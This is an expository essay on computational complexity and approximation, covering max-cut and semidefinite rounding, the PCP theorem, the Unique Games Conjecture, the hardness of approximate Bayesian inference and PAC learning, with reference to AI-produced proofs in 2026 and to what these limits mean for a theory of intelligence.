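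Assigning each station to a side by coin toss cuts each edge with probability one half, which gives a ratio of 0.5. For about twenty years nobody could guarantee a much better ratio. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method with a ratio of 0.878.

In a ring of five stations, each interfering with its two neighbours, the best cut has 4 edges. Cutting all 5 is impossible because, with two frequencies, the frequency must change an even number of times on the way round the ring and back to the starting station. Choosing each station's frequency by coin toss cuts 2.5 edges on average.

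If xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on station i's frequency, an edge between stations i and j contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if the frequencies differ and 0 if they match. Goemans and Williamson first made the problem easier by replacing each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are stations. The product xᵢxⱼ becomes the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows, so the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. This is 1 when the arrows are opposite, 1/2 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they coincide.

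Arrows that all lie along one line still represent ordinary assignments, so the best arrangement of arrows scores at least as high as the best cut. Mathematicians call a loosened problem like this a *relaxation*. This one is useful because semidefinite programming can quickly find the best arrangement of arrows to any desired accuracy, while no fast algorithm is known for finding the best cut.

For the ring, the best arrangement lies in a plane, with each arrow turned 144° from the one before. Five such turns make two full circles, so the fifth arrow is also 144° from the first. Each edge scores (1 − cos 144°)/2 ≈ 0.905, and the total is about 4.52.

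The second step turns the arrows back into frequencies. The method picks a random plane through the origin (in two dimensions, a random line) and gives one frequency to the arrows on one side and the other frequency to the rest. The chance that this separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180°. In the ring, that is 144/180 = 0.8 for each edge, so the average cut has 5 × 0.8 = 4 edges. No cut of the ring has more than 4 edges, so practically every random line must give a best cut, with exactly 4. The method also proves that this cut is the best, because the relaxation gives an upper bound of 4.52 and a cut has a whole number of edges.

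Other graphs are less favourable, but the same comparison works for each edge separately. An edge whose arrows form an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2 in the relaxation, and the random plane cuts it with probability θ/180°. At 90° both numbers are 0.5, and at 180° both are 1. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the worst angle in between, which is about 134°. There the score is 0.845 and the probability is 0.742, a ratio of 0.878. Every edge is therefore cut with probability at least 0.878 times its score, and summing over the edges shows that the average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value. The best cut is no larger than that value, so the method achieves at least 0.878 of the best cut on average, on any graph. A few repetitions make a result well below the average unlikely.

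### How the PCP theorem makes approximation hard

Upper limits like Håstad's 7/8 need a different kind of proof from the one for the travelling salesman, because the obvious reductions don't rule out good approximations. Such a reduction translates the road puzzle into a list of 3-SAT conditions that can all be met if and only if the round trip exists. But even if there is no round trip, some setting may still meet every condition except one, so an algorithm that met 99 per cent of the conditions would not show whether the trip exists.

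The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues completed in 1992, solves this problem. Every problem in NP has short proofs for its "yes" answers. The theorem provides a way to rewrite those proofs so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of symbols, chosen at random, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the answer is "no", any text offered as a proof fails at least half of the time.

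A spot check can catch one false step in a million pages because the rewriting spreads every step over the whole text. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a single random point will nearly always show that they differ. Other curves of low degree behave in much the same way. The rewritten proof records the values of such curves, and a single mistake in the original changes those values almost everywhere.

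Listing all the places the checker might choose to read produces a hard approximation problem. Each choice gives a condition on the few symbols read there. The symbols are the variables, and the text of a proof gives their values. If the answer is "yes", some assignment of values meets every condition, whereas if it is "no", every assignment breaks at least half of them. An efficient algorithm with a ratio above one half would tell the two cases apart, and so would solve an NP-hard problem. Translating these into conditions on three variables each shrinks the gap but doesn't close it, so it is NP-hard to get within some fixed percentage of the best answer to MAX-3SAT. Håstad designed a checker that reads so few symbols that the exact percentage could be determined.

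For maximum clique, an efficient algorithm that guarantees any fixed fraction of the largest group, however small, can be turned into one that guarantees a fraction as close to 1 as desired. The method uses a new network whose members are pairs of Facebook users. Two pairs are joined if their first members are friends or the same person, and their second members are too. A group of k mutual friends becomes a group of k² pairs. Conversely, any group of m mutually joined pairs contains at least √m mutual friends among either its first members or its second members. So an algorithm that guaranteed a quarter of the largest group in the new network would give half of the largest in the old one. Repeating the construction brings the fraction closer to 1 each time. Since the PCP theorem rules out some fraction below 1, it rules out every fixed fraction.

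Most other limits come from Håstad's theorem about equations. In one version, every variable is 0, 1 or 2, and every equation fixes the remainder when the sum of three variables is divided by 3. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies much more than a third, the fraction that a random assignment satisfies on average.

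Ni (2026), in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut...*, carried this gap over to the radio problem with three frequencies. Each variable becomes a station, and its value becomes the station's frequency. If an equation requires a remainder of 1 or 2, Ni joins its three stations with edges of weight 1 and joins each of them to a fourth station with an edge of weight 3. If exactly two of the three share a frequency, the sum leaves a remainder, and the fourth station can take the unused frequency, so the cut can weigh 2 + 9 = 11. If all three agree or all three differ, the sum leaves no remainder, and the cut weighs at most 9. This graph therefore allows a heavier cut when the sum leaves a remainder, and a second graph, with 18 edges, allows a heavier cut when it leaves none.

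The small graph cannot distinguish a remainder of 1 from a remainder of 2. Ni gets round this by swapping the values 1 and 2 throughout an assignment, which also swaps the remainders. If no assignment satisfies more than about a third of the equations, then neither the original nor the swapped version does, so at most about two thirds of the sums can be correct even when swapped remainders count as correct. A nearly solvable system therefore yields a graph with a cut of about 29/30 of the total weight, while a system where at most about a third of the equations can be satisfied yields one with no cut above about 9/10. This makes it NP-hard to achieve an approximation ratio better than 27/29, or about 0.931.

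The best method for three frequencies, however, achieves only about 0.836. For two frequencies, Goemans and Williamson's method achieves 0.878, while the best upper limit derived from Håstad's theorem was 16/17, or about 0.941. For decades nobody knew whether a better algorithm or a stronger impossibility proof could narrow the gap.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which would fill such gaps. It concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, where the two sides need only have the same remainder after division by a fixed prime p. It is called "unique" because the value of one variable in an equation determines the value of the other.

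If some assignment satisfies all the equations, finding it is easy. For each connected part of the system, an algorithm can try up to p values for one variable, using the equations to work out the others, until it finds no contradiction. If only 99 per cent of the equations can hold together, however, a chain of 300 equations will usually contain a false one, and every value after it will be wrong. The conjecture, as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz stated it in a talk announcement on Aaronson's blog, is that for a large enough p, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1 per cent of the equations in a system where 99 per cent can be satisfied.

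Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that, if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the exact limit for maximum cut. Roughly speaking, they replaced each variable with a group of vertices, one for every string of p plus and minus signs, and joined strings that differ in about 84.5 per cent of their places. Dividing the vertices by the sign in one chosen place cuts about 84.5 per cent of the edges, and the chosen place encodes a value for the variable. A cut that doesn't depend heavily on any single place gets at most about 74.2 per cent. A nearly solvable system of equations therefore leads to a graph with a cut of about 84.5 per cent, while a system in which only a small fraction of the equations can hold at once leads to a graph whose best cut is about 74.2 per cent. The same two percentages came up at 134°, the worst angle for the random plane, and their ratio is again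 0.878.

In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every *constraint satisfaction problem*, in which each variable takes a value from a fixed finite list and the goal is to meet as many conditions as possible, each involving a few variables. Maximum cut, MAX-3SAT and the three-frequency problem are all examples. If the conjecture is true, the same method gives the best ratio for every such problem: solve a semidefinite relaxation, then apply a suitable random rounding.

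One of OpenAI's models found a proof of the conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the release includes a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. He also reported that it includes direct proofs of the optimal limits for maximum cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems that don't rely on the conjecture, so the limits have two independent supports. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of the release, identifies the proof's main new device as a way of encoding values together with a random disturbance that rarely changes the result of decoding an honest encoding. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, describes the device as a new code with a noise test.

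Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than 0.878 of the maximum cut on all graphs. If no station interferes with more than d others, a method can do slightly better by letting each station's neighbours shift the threshold at which the random plane decides its frequency. Buhai and colleagues proved that this adds about 1/d to the ratio, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no efficient method can add much more. Raghavendra had conjectured a larger gain, of the order of 1/√d. Now that the Unique Games Conjecture is a theorem, the limit Buhai and colleagues proved assumes only that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

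The ratio also depends on what one counts. The assignment that leaves the fewest interfering pairs on the same frequency is also the one that maximises the cut. If the best assignment leaves 1 per cent of the pairs uncut, the random plane leaves about 6 per cent on average. That is only 5 per cent fewer cut pairs, but about six times as much remaining interference. No efficient method can guarantee a constant factor for the second count, again by the Unique Games theorem. This is awkward for a theory of intelligence, because adding a constant to all an agent's rewards normally doesn't change its best choices, yet it can turn a good approximation ratio into a worthless one.

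Some problems outside Raghavendra's family are also hard to approximate. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a proof, with a Lean certificate, that finding a lattice point within a polynomial factor of the smallest distance is NP-hard. The factor is some fixed power of n, so the problem stays hard even though the allowed error grows with the dimension. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, noted that the result doesn't need an assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

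### What the limits rest on

Each of these limits assumes that P differs from NP. If they were equal, a fast algorithm could find the maximum cut and the largest clique exactly, and the PCP theorem would still be true but would not rule out any efficient approximation. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it on the Computational Complexity blog. Aaronson had noticed that it was missing from the October release.

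In November Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries. The result means that no procedure that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent of an n × n table in a polynomial number of operations. Fortnow explains that this doesn't prove P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can also inspect the individual bits of their input.

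Researchers who wanted to know how slow exact solution must be, rather than merely that it isn't polynomial, often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n switches in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)),

where the O stands for an unstated constant factor, and Anthropic soon released an algorithm of its own with the same bound. Both count the settings that meet all the conditions, which also answers whether there are any.

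*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's method with a small example. It has three switches and two conditions, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings meet both conditions, but we can't treat the conditions separately because they share switch 2. The method replaces switch 2 in the second condition with a blend of switches 2 and 3, where T is the proportion of switch 3. At T = 0 the condition is unchanged. At T = 1 it uses only switch 3, so the conditions no longer share a switch and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these values, the count is given by 5 − 2T, a straight line. We can therefore calculate the line's height and slope at T = 1, where the problem splits into small pieces, and use them to find the true count at T = 0. In large problems the line becomes a more complicated curve, and most of the work is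 finding enough values of T where the problem nearly separates.

The new running time is subexponential (its exponent grows more slowly than n) but still far from polynomial. A polynomial nᶜ equals 2^(c · log₂ n), so a polynomial-time algorithm's exponent can grow no faster than a multiple of log n. Another subexponential time, 2^(n/log₂ n), comes to about 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000, or tens of trillions of years at a billion steps per second. An n³ algorithm would take one second. OpenAI's bound is larger, and even if its hidden constant were 1, it would allow about 10²²¹ steps for the same n, compared with 10³⁰¹ for trying every setting.

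The hidden constant is probably not 1. Dias and Lima calculate that if it is 3, the general bound beats trying every setting only for problems with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) finds that Anthropic's version also needs enormous problems before it gains anything, and proves that algorithms built on its plan gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. An agent with a 3-SAT problem is no better off than it was in September 2026. The method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem either because, as Fortnow notes, translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

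Most of what researchers had derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis still holds in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. In its modern form, it states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponents eventually exceed n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other power of n with an exponent below 1. The paper shows that, under this assumption, many known lower bounds hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For example, getting within some fixed percentage of the best answer to MAX-3SAT would take nearly exponential time. The limits of 7/8 and 0.878 never depended on the hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them.

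### Why a limit counts as a success

Maximum cut has a theory with a standard (the best cut), an efficient method guaranteed to reach 0.878 of that standard, and a proof that no efficient method has a better guarantee if P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture is true. Under those assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee 90 per cent of the maximum cut on every graph. Intractability, which was supposed to prevent a theory of this kind, is a premise of its sharpest theorem. Shannon's bound similarly limits how much can be sent reliably over a noisy line, but nobody took it to show that communication has no theory. Engineers used it to tell when a code was good enough to stop improving.

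The theory of maximum clique is just as sharp, but it poses a problem for the reply from approximation. The reply's third step requires efficient algorithms with useful guarantees for enough of an agent's problems, and that step fails for any problem proven to have no such algorithm. The proof for clique covers networks of every kind, including ones that encode the road puzzle and that nobody would meet by accident. People who look for groups of friends in real networks can exploit the fact that most users have few friends compared with the size of the network. If no user has more than 40 friends, a program can check every subset of each user's friends. That is at most about 10¹² subsets per user, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of users. A guarantee for clique therefore requires stating which networks the agent will face.

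## Bayesian inference: a task that stays hard when approximated

Maximum clique remains hard even when an answer far from the best is acceptable. The same is true of Bayesian inference, working out what to believe from evidence, which an agent must do constantly if it does not fully know its environment. Solomonoff's method of prediction treats every program as a hypothesis, so no computer can carry it out. With a finite list of hypotheses, inference is computable, but finding either an exact or an approximate answer is NP-hard in general.

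### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h once an agent has seen evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

Here P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence overall.

Suppose a patient has a cold with probability 0.1 and, independently, hay fever with probability 0.1. The patient sneezes with probability 0.9 if they have at least one and 0.1 if they have neither. The chance of having at least one is 0.19, so the overall probability of sneezing is 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.252. If the patient sneezes, the probability of a cold rises to 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.252, or about 0.36. If a test then shows hay fever, the probability of a cold falls back to 0.1, because the hay fever already accounts for the sneezing.

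This model is a small *Bayesian network*, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1985. It has three variables, with arrows from "cold" and "hay fever" to "sneezing". The arrows in a Bayesian network never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state is the product of the matching table entries. For example, the probability of a cold, no hay fever and sneezing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

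Networks can describe large models compactly. A hundred yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) complete states, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 800 rows. This compactness does not make inference fast. The obvious way to find P(cold | sneezing) is to add up the probabilities of all the states with sneezing, and a network of a hundred variables could have 10²⁹ or more of them.

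### Why even a rough answer is hard

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof relies on turning a logical formula into a network. Johan Kwisthout gives a small example in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016). In terms of switches, the formula is "neither switch 1 nor switch 2 is on, and switch 3 is off".

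Each switch becomes a variable without parents that is on with probability 1/2. Each logical step becomes a further variable, whose table contains only zeros and ones. The step "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", for instance, has those two switches as parents and is true with probability 1 if at least one of them is on, and with probability 0 otherwise. The last variable is true exactly when the whole formula is. The three switches have eight equally likely settings, and only one of them, with everything off, makes the formula true. The last variable is therefore true with probability 1/8. For any formula with n switches,

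P(formula is true) = (number of settings that make it true) / 2ⁿ.

This probability is above zero if and only if some setting makes the formula true, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a setting exists. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast method for exact inference would solve 3-SAT quickly. It would also count the solutions, because multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives their number. Most complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one.

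Now suppose an agent will accept any estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true probability p, so anywhere from p/(1 + ε) to p(1 + ε). Such an estimate is zero exactly when p is zero, so the agent can use it to tell whether the formula has a solution. This is true whether the permitted factor is 1.01 or a million. Unless P equals NP, then, no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within any such factor.

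Counting solutions can be intractable even when at least one is sure to exist, so the difficulty goes beyond telling zero from very small numbers. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied restricted formulas, including some that always have a solution. For example, if every condition requires only that at least one of certain switches be on, turning on all the switches meets every condition. Roth proved that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable, and that approximating the count is also intractable for most of the restricted kinds in the study.

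Accepting an error of a fixed size, say ±0.1, doesn't make conditional probabilities such as P(cold | sneezing) easy to compute either. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed error below 1/2, even if the agent has observed only one variable and no variable has more than three parents. A program that always prints 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error than that on arbitrary networks.

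A small addition to the formula network makes this less surprising. Take a formula with 30 switches and add a warning light that comes on if the formula is true or if the light has a fault. Let the fault have probability 2⁻⁶⁰, and suppose the light is on. If the formula has no solution, only a fault can explain the light, so P(fault | light) is 1. If the formula has even one solution, it is true with probability at least 2⁻³⁰, which is about a billion times the probability of a fault, so P(fault | light) is less than one in a billion. An estimate with an error of up to 0.49 would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution. Even a fast randomised method that succeeded with high probability would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, which complexity theorists do not expect to exist, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

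### What sampling can do

Statisticians nevertheless estimate probabilities every day by simulation. To draw one sample from a network, a program goes through the variables in order, parents first, and picks each value at random with the probabilities in its table. The fraction of samples in which a statement is true is an estimate of its probability. A bound due to Wassily Hoeffding limits the error after n independent samples:

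P(error greater than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Stochastic Simulation*, calculates that 18,445 samples are enough for an error below 0.01 at least 95 per cent of the time. For an error below 0.1, 185 are enough. The required number does not depend on the size of the network, although each sample takes longer in a larger one.

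This guarantee applies to an NP-hard problem, but only for unconditional probabilities and errors of a fixed size. If a formula with 30 switches has one solution, all 18,445 samples will almost certainly make it false. The estimate is then zero, which is well within 0.01 of the true value, 2⁻³⁰, but doesn't show whether the formula has a solution.

The simplest way to take evidence into account is to discard every sample that conflicts with it. In a fire-alarm example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, someone sees smoke but hears no report of people leaving the building. This combination has probability 0.0128, so a program keeps about 13 of every 1,000 samples. To keep 18,445, it would have to draw about 1.4 million, which is easy. But if the evidence has probability 2⁻³⁰, the program keeps about one sample in a billion. Keeping 18,445 would then take 2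 × 10¹³ draws, or about 230 days at a million draws per second.

Evidence this improbable is ordinary. If an agent makes 30 independent yes-or-no observations, each with even odds, whatever combination of results it sees had a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The textbook makes the same point about complicated models in general, and adds that people often consult a diagnostic model because they have observed something unusual.

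More sophisticated samplers steer their draws towards the evidence and are often far faster. Dagum and Luby's theorem applies to them as well, so each must be either slow or very inaccurate on some networks. It can also be hard to know when to stop. For an estimate within a given factor, the number of samples needed grows as the true probability shrinks, and it is infinite if the probability is zero. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard to determine even whether this number is finite. A program that has found no example of the event after a billion draws may have no practical way to tell whether a billion more would produce one.

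### Whether minds can approximate

Cognitive scientists have modelled vision, language, movement control and how people guess each other's goals as Bayesian inference. Critics objected that these models require computations that no brain could finish in time. Supporters mostly accepted that exact inference was intractable and replied that the mind only approximates it.

In their 2011 letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied that this defence is mathematically unfounded as it stands. They argued that calling a method approximate does not show that it is fast, because approximate inference is also intractable unless the inputs are restricted. They did not deny that minds use quick, inexact methods. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, later made a related argument about machine learning.

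Their example was the *most probable explanation*. Given a network and some observations, the task is to find the most probable combination of true and false values for all the hypotheses. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

A modeller whose sampling program works well may doubt that approximate Bayesian inference is intractable. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute the conflict to scope: the model covers every possible network, while the program has succeeded on the small share of them for which inference is feasible. Success in the laboratory is thus good evidence that some easy class of inputs exists, but it doesn't identify the class or show that the inputs people meet in everyday life belong to it.

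"Approximate" can also mean different things here. Suppose the most probable explanation of some symptoms is that the patient has diseases A and B, with probability 0.40, and the next is C and D, with probability 0.39. The second explanation is nearly as probable as the first, but a doctor who acted on it would treat neither A nor B. The explanation "A alone" shares a disease with the best explanation, but its probability might be only 0.001. In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish closeness in probability, closeness in content, and a high chance of finding the best explanation.

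They ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable to define the kind of approximation. If approximating in that sense is still NP-hard, the modeller should name features of the input that are limited in the situations where people do well, prove that the task is tractable when those features are limited, and give evidence that they are limited in those situations. This is a stricter version of the third step in the reply from approximation, and it replaces a general hope with a claim that could prove false for a particular model.

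### Restrictions that make inference tractable

The most useful restriction for exact inference is on the shape of the network. In a chain of 1,000 true-or-false variables, each depending only on the one before, a program can start at one end and carry forward only the probabilities that the current variable is true and that it is false. It reaches the other end in a few thousand steps, although the variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. *Treewidth* measures roughly how many variables a program has to consider together in a network. It is 1 for a chain and grows as the connections become less local.

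Exact inference takes about cᵗ · n steps in a network with n variables, at most c values per variable and treewidth t. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, that is about a million steps. With ten values per variable, it is 10¹³. With two values but a treewidth of 50, it is about 10¹⁸, which would take 36 years at a billion steps per second. An agent can therefore apply Bayes' rule exactly if its networks have small treewidth and few values per variable.

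Kwisthout also cites a 2010 proof that exact inference cannot be efficient unless treewidth is bounded. That proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has not held as stated since October 2026. The positive result doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

Different restrictions help approximate inference, and they mostly concern the probabilities. Kwisthout shows that if the evidence is not too improbable, drawing samples and discarding those that contradict the evidence gives a conditional probability to within any fixed error in a feasible time. An agent can check this condition as it goes, because Hoeffding's bound depends on how many samples it has kept. If the number of parents of each variable is also limited, an efficient deterministic method can give the same guarantee, but limiting the number of parents alone is not enough.

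Another approach is to exclude near-certainties. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace their earlier hardness result to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins explains that their algorithm needs a limit on how much a variable's parents can change the probability of any of its values. The parents in the sneezing example change the probability of sneezing by a factor of at most 9, but those in the formula network can change a probability from 0 to 1, so no limit exists. With such a limit and only a few observations, the algorithm efficiently estimates a conditional probability to within any fixed factor.

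The restriction to a few observations is serious. Kwisthout reports that with many observations the problem is NP-hard again, however weakly the variables influence one another. Many weak pieces of evidence can together be as strong as one nearly conclusive piece. If ten independent symptoms are each nine times as likely with a disease as without it, together they are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely.

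Some tasks become tractable only if one both approximates the solution and restricts the inputs. Kwisthout and van Rooij consider an agent that wants the explanation that is best in the most possible worlds, where a world is one way of filling in the unobserved variables. Their method picks worlds at random, finds the best explanation in each and takes a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 80 per cent of the worlds, 25 samples give it a majority at least 98 per cent of the time. If two explanations split the worlds 50.1 to 49.9, it takes more than a million samples to find the winner with 99 per cent confidence, and the margin can be far smaller in a large network. The method is efficient if the treewidth is small, the variables have few values and one explanation is best in a clear majority of worlds, but solving the task exactly is intractable even under these conditions.

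Such results also lead to predictions about people. Kwisthout and van Rooij describe an analysis of a model of how listeners work out what a speaker intends. In the model, inferring the intention is tractable if one intention is much more probable than the rest and the speaker has few other goals. If the model is right, listeners should become slow or unreliable when speakers pursue many goals at once, which an experiment could test.

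The claim that human beliefs satisfy the restrictions has much weaker support than the mathematical results. Kwisthout and van Rooij argue for small treewidth by analogy. Limiting treewidth keeps a learning program from fitting accidental features of its data, and people presumably avoid this as well, so their mental networks may also have small treewidth. They know of no study that directly confirms the agreement between worlds. Some natural models have large treewidth. If each pixel of an image depends on its neighbours, the network for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a treewidth of at least 1,000. People interpret such pictures in a fraction of a second, so they must be using some other restriction or a different model.

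### Whether approximating Bayes' rule is rational

The philosopher Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that even if minds do run the sampling methods in these models, this would not make people rational in the sense most Bayesian philosophers mean. Those philosophers require beliefs to agree exactly with Bayes' rule, and a mind that approximates can depart far from it.

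Levy's main example is judging whether a tower of bricks will fall. According to one well-known model, people simulate the tower in their heads, with some uncertainty about where the bricks are, and run "only one or a few samples", where a physicist would run thousands. In a 2020 experiment on this kind of judgement, people rated a combination of two events, such as the tower falling and the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones, as more probable than one of those events alone. The combination cannot be more probable, because it never happens without both events. Defenders of the model later explained the error by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene.

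Even unbiased sampling can produce this mistake. Suppose the tower falls with probability 0.6 and the combination has probability 0.5. If someone runs five simulations to judge the first and five new ones to judge the second, they will judge the combination more probable about 26 per cent of the time. With 18,445 simulations for each, this would practically never happen. Using the same five simulations for both questions would also prevent it.

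One answer to Levy is that people are at least approximately rational. Levy replies that a method can be called "approximate" if someone deliberately chose it as a substitute that takes less computation than the full calculation, or if it comes very close to the right answer. Levy says that neither is usually true of these models, which seems correct for beliefs. With five samples, Hoeffding's bound guarantees an error below 0.61 at 95 per cent confidence. This is a weaker guarantee than always answering 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. The sampling methods gained their good reputation in physics and statistics, where people run them for much longer.

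Another answer is resource-rational analysis, which judges a mind by how well it uses its limited computing power. Levy objects that this changes the question from what one should believe to what is most useful to do. But the second question is the relevant one for a theory of intelligence, because the definition of intelligence concerns an agent's choices. Exact Bayesian belief can remain the standard even if no agent attains it, provided that someone can prove how much worse an agent does by falling short.

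Approximating can do little harm when the stakes are even. If a tower will fall with probability 0.9, someone who calculates exactly bets that it will fall and wins 90 per cent of the time. Someone who follows the majority of five simulations wins about 89 per cent of the time, and someone who runs only one wins 82 per cent. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000 and a £50 precaution would prevent the loss. The expected loss is £100, so the precaution is worth buying. Five simulations will contain no loss 95 per cent of the time, so anyone who relies on them will usually not buy it.

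## Learning human behaviour from examples: a disputed proof of impossibility

Bayes' rule requires a model. The doctor in the sneezing example already has the tables of probabilities, and the person judging the tower already knows roughly how bricks fall. An agent without a model has to learn one from examples, which raises the question of how many examples and how much computing time it needs. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that no feasible computation can learn to behave like a human being, even very roughly. If they are right, the reply from approximation fails for one of the most natural ways to build an intelligent agent.

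### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard definition of successful learning comes from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. In his framework, an unknown rule gives every possible input a label, such as "edible" or "poisonous" for a mushroom. The learner sees correctly labelled examples drawn at random from some distribution, then outputs a hypothesis about the rule. Learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution.

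This is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to ε, which allows for kinds of input too rare to have turned up in the sample. The learner must succeed whatever the distribution is, and it counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the inputs, the size of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition of success therefore includes approximation.

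If the learner knows that the rule is on a finite list H of hypotheses, it can choose any hypothesis that fits all its examples, provided that it has seen at least

m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

of them. Suppose each mushroom has 20 yes-or-no features, and the rule requires some of them to be present and some to be absent. Each feature is then required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3²⁰ possible rules, about 3.5 billion. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, 532 mushrooms are enough.

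The proof has two steps. First, a hypothesis that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of mushrooms correctly labels 532 random ones with probability below 0.95⁵³², or about 1.4 in a trillion. Second, even if nearly all 3.5 billion hypotheses were that bad, the chance that any of them fitted the whole sample would be less than 1 per cent.

A program can also find a fitting rule quickly. Its first rule requires every feature to be both present and absent, and the program then removes each requirement that an edible example fails to meet. It never removes a requirement of the true rule, because every edible mushroom meets those, so it can wrongly reject an edible mushroom but never accepts a poisonous one. The reply from approximation therefore succeeds for this small problem.

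The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, imagines someone who gives an AI thirty sums from a household budget. The AI adds the small numbers correctly but answers 66 for 6 + 58. If only one sum in thirty has a number that large, a program that gets all such sums wrong still has an error of about 3 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit. Someone who then used it for a company's accounts, where large numbers are common, might find that almost every figure is wrong.

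### Rules that are easy to compute and hard to learn

The bound on m grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so the list can be enormous. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of at most a million bits. If one of them gives the correct labels, about 69 million examples are enough to learn it to within 1 per cent error, with 99 per cent confidence. But the bound applies only to the number of examples, not to the time it takes to find a program that fits them.

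A cipher shows how long that time can be. Suppose a machine encrypts numbers with a secret 128-bit key, and a learner sees some of the numbers, each with the first bit of its encrypted version. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of 1 per cent. Anyone with the key can compute the bit instantly, but a learner that tried a billion keys every second would need around 10²² years to try them all.

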